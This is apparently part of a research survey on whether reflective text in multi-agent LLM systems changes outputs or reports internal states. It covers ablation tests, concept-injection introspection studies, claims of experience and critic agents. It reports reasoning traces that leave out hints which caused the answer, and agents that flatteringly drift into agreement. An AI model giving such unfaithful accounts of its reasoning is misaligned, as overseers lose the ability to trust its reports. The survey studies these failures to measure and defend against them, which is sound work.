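Nepal and colleagues doubt that better wording would be enough to fix the agent that rarely challenged its users. They propose adding a separate critic, a second model whose only job is to raise one counterpoint per session, and logging how many it delivers. They have not tested this design, and the trial included too few challenges to offer much evidence on whether more would help.

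## Whether the reflection is more than role-play

A harness can log every counterpoint that a critic writes, but the log doesn't show whether the counterpoints do anything. Someone who describes a system as reflecting may be making any of three claims, each bolder than the one before:

1. The system writes text that reads like reflection.
2. That text changes later output because of its content.
3. The text reports a state that the model is in, and the state helped to cause the report.

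Suppose the actor in the bat-and-ball exchange writes "I'm not sure about that subtraction" and then changes its answer from 10 cents to 5. Reading the sentence shows only that it sounds reflective. To test whether the sentence changed the answer, a researcher has to alter or remove it and rerun the rest of the exchange. To test whether it reports real uncertainty, the researcher has to alter the model's activations and check whether the sentence changes too.

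One experiment tests how the reflection text affects what follows it, and the other tests how the model's internal state affects the text. Success in one therefore doesn't predict success in the other. A model can invent a doubt that leads it to recheck its answer usefully, or it can accurately report a doubt too late to affect the answer.

### The role-play account and a reply

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives an influential reason for claiming only that these systems produce reflective text. A chatbot's prompt describes a character, and the model continues the conversation as such a character plausibly would. The training data has many examples of people doubting, confessing and changing their minds, so the model has plenty of material for a character who does the same.

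They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. The chatbot doesn't choose an object at the start, and only gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the person gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. An inner voice that confesses a long-hidden fear may work the same way. If rerunning the dialogue from the same point produces different fears, no particular fear was there beforehand.

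On this account, which Shanahan and colleagues call "role-play all the way down", the model has no beliefs or goals of its own and no true voice behind its characters. The helpful assistant is a role just as the superego is, so deleting the superego's role prompt leaves the model playing another role and does not reveal a real opinion.

The account describes base models, which developers have not yet trained further to be assistants. Its authors thought the distinction between the model and its characters might start to break down after that training. Most agents in reflective systems run on models that have had such training, so the account may not fully apply to them.

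The strongest reply accepts that the agents are playing roles but denies that this makes their reflection pointless. Shanahan and colleagues concede much of this, noting that an agent with access to email or a bank account can do real harm while playing a role. They also mention an easy fix for twenty questions, which is to have the chatbot write down an object where the player can't see it. If the hidden note says "teapot", the player can later check the chatbot's answers against it, and a regenerated reply should still name a teapot. A harness does something similar when it stores a private exchange between an actor and a critic. The critic in the bat-and-ball exchange is also playing a role, but its arithmetic is still correct.

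This reply shows that role-played reflection can change a model's output, but experiments are needed to tell whether it does so in a given system. The reply also does not make the hidden note a report of an internal state, because the note creates the commitment it describes.

### Deleting, replacing and corrupting a reflection

Researchers can test the effect of a reflection by changing it, keeping everything before it the same and generating the answer again.

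| Change to the reflection | Result if its content helps | Another explanation for that result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | The answer gets worse | The model has less text to work with |
| Replace it with neutral text of equal length | The answer gets worse | The neutral text is a distraction |
| Replace it with a reflection on another problem | The answer gets worse | The wrong reflection misleads the model |
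| Insert an error | The answer follows the error | The model copies any confident statement |
| Reword it without changing its meaning | The answer stays the same | The model ignores the reflection altogether |

Because every result has a rival explanation, the tests work best in combination. Let *A*(own) be the accuracy with the system's own reflection, *A*(other) the accuracy with a reflection on another problem, and *A*(none) the accuracy with no reflection. Then

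*A*(own) − *A*(none) = [*A*(own) − *A*(other)] + [*A*(other) − *A*(none)].

The first bracket is the advantage of the right content, and the second is the effect of having any reflection at all. Suppose accuracy is 50% with no reflection, 58% with a reflection from another problem and 60% with the system's own. Eight of the ten points gained would then come from having any reflection, perhaps because it makes the model more careful. If the borrowed reflection misleads the model instead, the first bracket overstates the value of the right content, so a run with neutral text is also useful.

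If a model's answer does not follow an error inserted into its reflection, the model may have ignored the reflection, or it may have caught the error and corrected it. The text after the error can help to show which happened. If the answers always follow the error, the reflection does influence them, but the model is poor at judging whether an objection is valid.

Few studies of reflective multi-agent systems have run the full set of tests, though several experiments described above include parts of it. Shinn and colleagues' Rust experiment included a deletion test, and the misreading of "double_the_difference" in Ozer and colleagues' system was in effect an error inserted by accident. Hao and colleagues' experiment with filler showed that text can have an effect even without useful content. Reflections therefore influence actors at least sometimes, but it is unclear how often their content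 is responsible or whether the influence helps.

### What reasoning traces leave out

Researchers had already developed most of these tests for the reasoning of single models. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cut the written reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it and replaced it with filler. The answer depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and hardly at all in others. Filler did not reproduce the benefit of written reasoning, so extra computation alone could not explain that benefit. The models tested predate current reasoning models.

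In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. This text mostly confirmed the answer and rarely changed it. Stopping the trace early, once a likely answer had appeared, saved about a quarter of the tokens and lowered accuracy by about 3%. This large-scale deletion test suggests that late reflection uses many tokens for a small gain in accuracy, though it is still useful in the rare cases where it catches an error.

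The 2026 experiments with words such as "wait", described above, are consistent with this. They suggest that the checking is sometimes real, but that the tone of the text is a poor guide to when it is.

Text that influences an answer can still give a misleading account of where the answer came from. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a model switched to the hinted option. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning trace mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. The traces that didn't mention the hint may still have influenced the answer, but they left out a known cause of it.

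People also make up reasons after they have decided. In *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) consider the objection that a model's after-the-fact reasons may therefore be humanlike and good enough. They answer that people's justifications, however imperfect, still draw on memories, values and beliefs about causes, whereas a model can produce text in the form of a justification without drawing on any of these. They argue this without testing it. The hint experiment supports them in part, since it shows that a model's stated reasons can differ from what caused its answer, but people fail similar tests. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites decades of psychological research in which people confidently gave wrong explanations of their own behaviour.

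### Stated views and later conduct

An agent's description of itself would still be useful if it predicted what the agent did next. Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* with seven small open models. Each agent had a demographic profile and rated from 1 to 5 how much it agreed with a statement, on subjects from taxes to whether Coca-Cola is better than Pepsi. It also answered nine yes-or-no questions about how easily other people change its mind. The researchers then paired agents to discuss the subject, and a judge model scored how much they agreed at the end, from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement).

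Agents with similar ratings agreed more, as expected. But in the experiments with Qwen2.5 7B, even pairs with ratings at opposite ends of the scale had average agreement scores between 3.5 and 3.7, which is above neutral. Fewer than 1% of all conversations scored below 3. Agents that shared a strong dislike agreed 0.62 points less than agents that shared a strong liking, even though the partners' views matched in both cases. When partners held opposite views, agents that had described themselves as open to persuasion did not reliably agree more than those that had described themselves as stubborn.

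All seven models passed the simplest tests, which checked whether agents agreed more when their views were closer or when they were more open. None passed the test of whether opposed agents disagree as strongly as like-minded agents agree. That test is demanding, and polite people might fail it too. The judge was also a small model, which may have given too few low scores despite receiving a labelled example of each score. Some agents may really have changed their minds. Asking agents for a private answer after the conversation would have helped to separate persuasion from politeness.

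Mooney and colleagues' results are still evidence against treating an agent's stated view as a report of a lasting attitude. If an agent strongly rejects a statement on a questionnaire and then drifts into mild agreement with someone who supports it, the rating shows how the model answers questionnaires in that role. A superego that declares itself strict in its opening message may be just as accommodating.

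### Planting a concept

To test directly whether a model can report an internal state, a researcher needs to know what the state is. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic solved this problem by creating the state himself. In a study first published in October 2025, Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, set four conditions for introspection:

- **Accuracy:** the description of the state is correct.
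- **Grounding:** a different state would have led to a different description.
- **Internality:** the model does not work out its state by reading its own earlier output.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers something about the state, such as that a thought is out of place, before putting it into words. An urge to say "love" that comes out as "I am thinking about love" is not enough.

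His main experiment used steering. For each of 50 words, he recorded the model's activations after the request "Tell me about" that word and subtracted the average for other words to get a direction that represents the concept. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The prompt did not contain the word, but he added its direction to the model's activations while it replied.

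A reply counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, none of the ordinary released Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 trials. The injections also did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no.

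The model failed more often than it succeeded. After one injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When the injection was too strong, the concept took over the reply. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just two of 50 replies suggested introspection. Successful replies also included details that nobody could check, such as a thought feeling intense or artificial. Lindsey thinks many of these were probably invented.

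#### Detecting without naming

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with two large open models and 821 concepts, injecting the concepts at many layers. The percentages leave out incoherent replies.

| | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injected thought, best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
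| False alarms without injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong names that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

Lindsey's 20% counts only answers that gave the right name, so it should be compared with the second row, not the first. The true false-alarm rate could still be almost 10% after 30 trials with no false alarms, and about 6% after 50.

The wrong names suggest that the models could register that something was unusual without having access to what it was. If they had partial access, a wrong name should at least resemble the planted concept. Instead, the models fell back on common, concrete and pleasant words, above all "apple". Lederman and Mahowald then found three ways to separate detecting from naming:

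- **Showing the word.** They made the model's earlier reply consist of the planted word, such as "Bread", instead of "Ok". At one layer, this raised Qwen's correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%, while the largest gain in detection at any layer was 11.4 points.
- **Stopping the injection early.** When they stopped steering at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected the injection almost as often, but at later layers it mentioned the concept much less.
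- **Timing the reply.** Wrong names appeared after about 12 words. Right ones appeared after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer, as if continued steering had gradually pushed the concept into the text.

Steering a model towards "bread" makes it more likely to write "bread" whatever the question, so a model can name a concept without introspecting on its content.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, found a matching division inside Google's Gemma 3 27B. By default, a set of "gate" features promotes the answer "no". Other features, which respond to many kinds of disturbance in the activations, can suppress the gates and allow a "yes". Naming the concept depends on largely different mechanisms in later layers.

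The ability to detect injected thoughts seems to come from post-training. The base version of Gemma reported an injected thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, whose training stages are public, detection without false alarms first appeared after preference training. Training also hides some of this ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

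#### Other explanations for a "yes"

Planting a concept in a model might simply make it more likely to answer "yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found this in Llama 3.1 8B. Injections made the model more likely to report a planted thought, but they also made it more likely to answer "yes" to "Can humans breathe underwater?", by enough to account for the whole effect. The paper acknowledges that much larger models may not have this problem.

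Lederman and Mahowald found little general bias of this kind in their models but did find a narrower one. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report a thought injected into another model as one injected into itself. Even at a layer and strength where it distinguished the two, in 29% of trials it reported feeling as though it had hands, and in 16.3% of coherent replies it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported thoughts injected into itself more often than it gave either of those answers, so some effect remained after these controls.

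Singh and colleagues raised a different objection. In Lindsey's experiment, an injection is the only unusual event, so a model could succeed by detecting that anything at all is odd. They added a condition in which they left the model's activations unchanged but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both detected real injections without many false alarms, often reported an injected thought in this condition too. This result alone is weak evidence, because the models had no option to blame the prompt. When the researchers added that option, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection", while Qwen tended to report no intervention.

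A model that fails this test may still be capable of introspection, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge, just as a person can notice an intrusive thought without knowing where it came from. A model could also pass without introspecting, since a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever their total size exceeds a threshold would do well without representing anything about its own thoughts. Singh and colleagues want evidence of a separate process that monitors the others, and the circuit in Gemma is a first step towards such evidence.

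Lindsey also has some evidence on whether models can tell their thoughts from the text they read. He planted an unrelated concept in a model while it read a sentence. The Claude models could often name the concept when asked about their thoughts and still copy out the sentence. But he did not test whether they can tell a planted concept from an obsession that comes from the prompt, and Singh and colleagues had no access to the Claude model he tested.

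Detection in the larger models probably counts as introspection in the strict sense, although they detect only that something is unusual. The evidence for their reports of what the unusual thing is, and how it feels, is much weaker.

### Claims of experience

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, prompted seven models to focus on their own focusing and to keep feeding their output back into their input. They then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. Six of the models described an experience in 66% to 100% of trials. The same six did so in at most 2% of trials when they had first written about Roman history or about consciousness as a concept, or had been given no preparation.

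The seventh model, Claude Opus 4, described an experience in every trial after the self-referential prompt, but also in every trial with no preparation. The other six never did when asked the same question without preparation. Developers train their models to talk about consciousness in different ways, and the rate of such claims partly reflects that training.

Berg and colleagues then tested whether the claims were role-play. In Llama 3.3 70B, they steered features whose labels refer to deception and role-play, and asked the model directly whether it was conscious. It answered yes in 96% of trials with these features suppressed and in 16% with them amplified. They argue that if the claims were role-play, amplifying these features should have produced more of them. Suppressing the features also made the model's answers on TruthfulQA more truthful (44%, against 20% with amplification). They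 suggest that the model may be role-playing when it denies having experiences, but they do not claim that it is conscious.

This reading faces several objections, some of which Berg and colleagues raise. Suppressing the features may weaken a trained habit of denying consciousness. Berg and colleagues found no similar effect on violent or sexual requests, which makes a general loosening of the model's training less likely, but denying consciousness could be a separate habit. The model could also imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as role-play, in which case the role-play features would not be involved. Even if the features track honesty, the model's honest reports could still be wrong.

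Another problem is that Berg and colleagues' experiment can't show that the reports are grounded. Lindsey changed the state that the model was supposed to report, but Berg and colleagues changed features that seem to affect which claims the model makes, and they had no independent measure of any experience. *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) shows how easily steering can produce introspective language. In one run, a small Llama model whose prompt described it as mere statistical pattern-matching with no inner life used six introspective expressions. With steering along one direction, it used 952, along with invented words such as "nexarion".

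### An agent told to be the unconscious

The three claims are clearly distinct in the Psychodynamic Model. Its unconsciousness agent responded to the locked car with "You're boiling inside." The line reads like a suppressed feeling coming to the surface, so the system does write reflective text.

A researcher could test whether the line changes anything by deleting it, and also by replacing it with neutral text or with a line from another situation, such as relief at a cancelled meeting. If the character's reply becomes firmer only after the angry line, the line's content matters. The researcher could also insert an error, such as having the unconscious complain about a stolen car. The final action should then either mention a theft or show that another agent corrected the mistake.

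The claim that the line reports a state is much harder to support, because it isn't clear whose state that would be. The character has no activations. The other agents do, but the unconsciousness agent receives only their messages, so anything it writes about the self-awareness agent is inferred from text. Because of this design, its statements about that agent fail Lindsey's internality condition. The same applies to any critic that claims to know what an actor was "really" thinking, unless the harness gives it access to the actor's activations.

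The model may well represent anger while it writes the angry line. But it was prompted to express repressed feelings, and a representation that helps produce angry words is not in itself a report about anger. A researcher could look for such a report by injecting calm or anger into the activations while keeping the role prompt fixed, then asking the model which was present. The role would probably interfere with this test. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma detected injections best as an ordinary assistant, and that putting the same questions into a story or giving the speakers names led it to make up reports. An instruction to be the unconscious likewise gives the model a character, along with a strong expectation of what that character will reveal.

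### Scripts taken for findings, and critics that reassure

Researchers who run such systems can mistake their own instructions for results. A superego agent told to be suspicious will express suspicion, so its transcript is better evidence about the role prompt than about minds. Agreement between agents can mislead in the same way. Li and colleagues imagine a simulated town meeting on flood insurance where agents playing rural residents, planners and poor tenants all come to support one subsidy plan. The agents cite fairness and resilience but don't mention the loss of homes and of income from land. A policymaker could take this for a compromise, although no agent had weighed those losses. The danger also exists in real systems, as Mooney and colleagues' agents hardly ever disagreed.

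Users face this risk too. A voice that speaks fluently about someone's hidden anxiety may seem to have discovered it, when the model has only written what an anxious voice would plausibly say. This may have happened to the InnerPond participant who began to suspect an anxiety he had never noticed. Designers can reduce the risk by showing users the role prompt, including the facts about them that it contains, and by generating the voice several times. A "discovery" that changes each time resembles the object in twenty questions, which the model generates only when asked to reveal it.

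A critic agent can do harm by approving. If *w* is the share of answers that are wrong, *m* the share of wrong answers that the critic approves and *k* the share of right answers that it approves, then the share of approved answers that are wrong is

*wm* / [*wm* + (1 − *w*)*k*].

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of answers are wrong and that the critic approves 95% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. It is then eight times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one, but 6.6% of the answers it approves are still wrong, compared with 10% before the review. If it approves right and wrong answers at the same rate, its approval is no evidence that an answer is right, however thoughtful its comments sound.

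Operators can estimate *m* by planting known errors in the actor's drafts and counting how many the critic approves. They also need to check whether the actor corrects the errors the critic catches, because the log records an objection as a review even if the actor ignores it.
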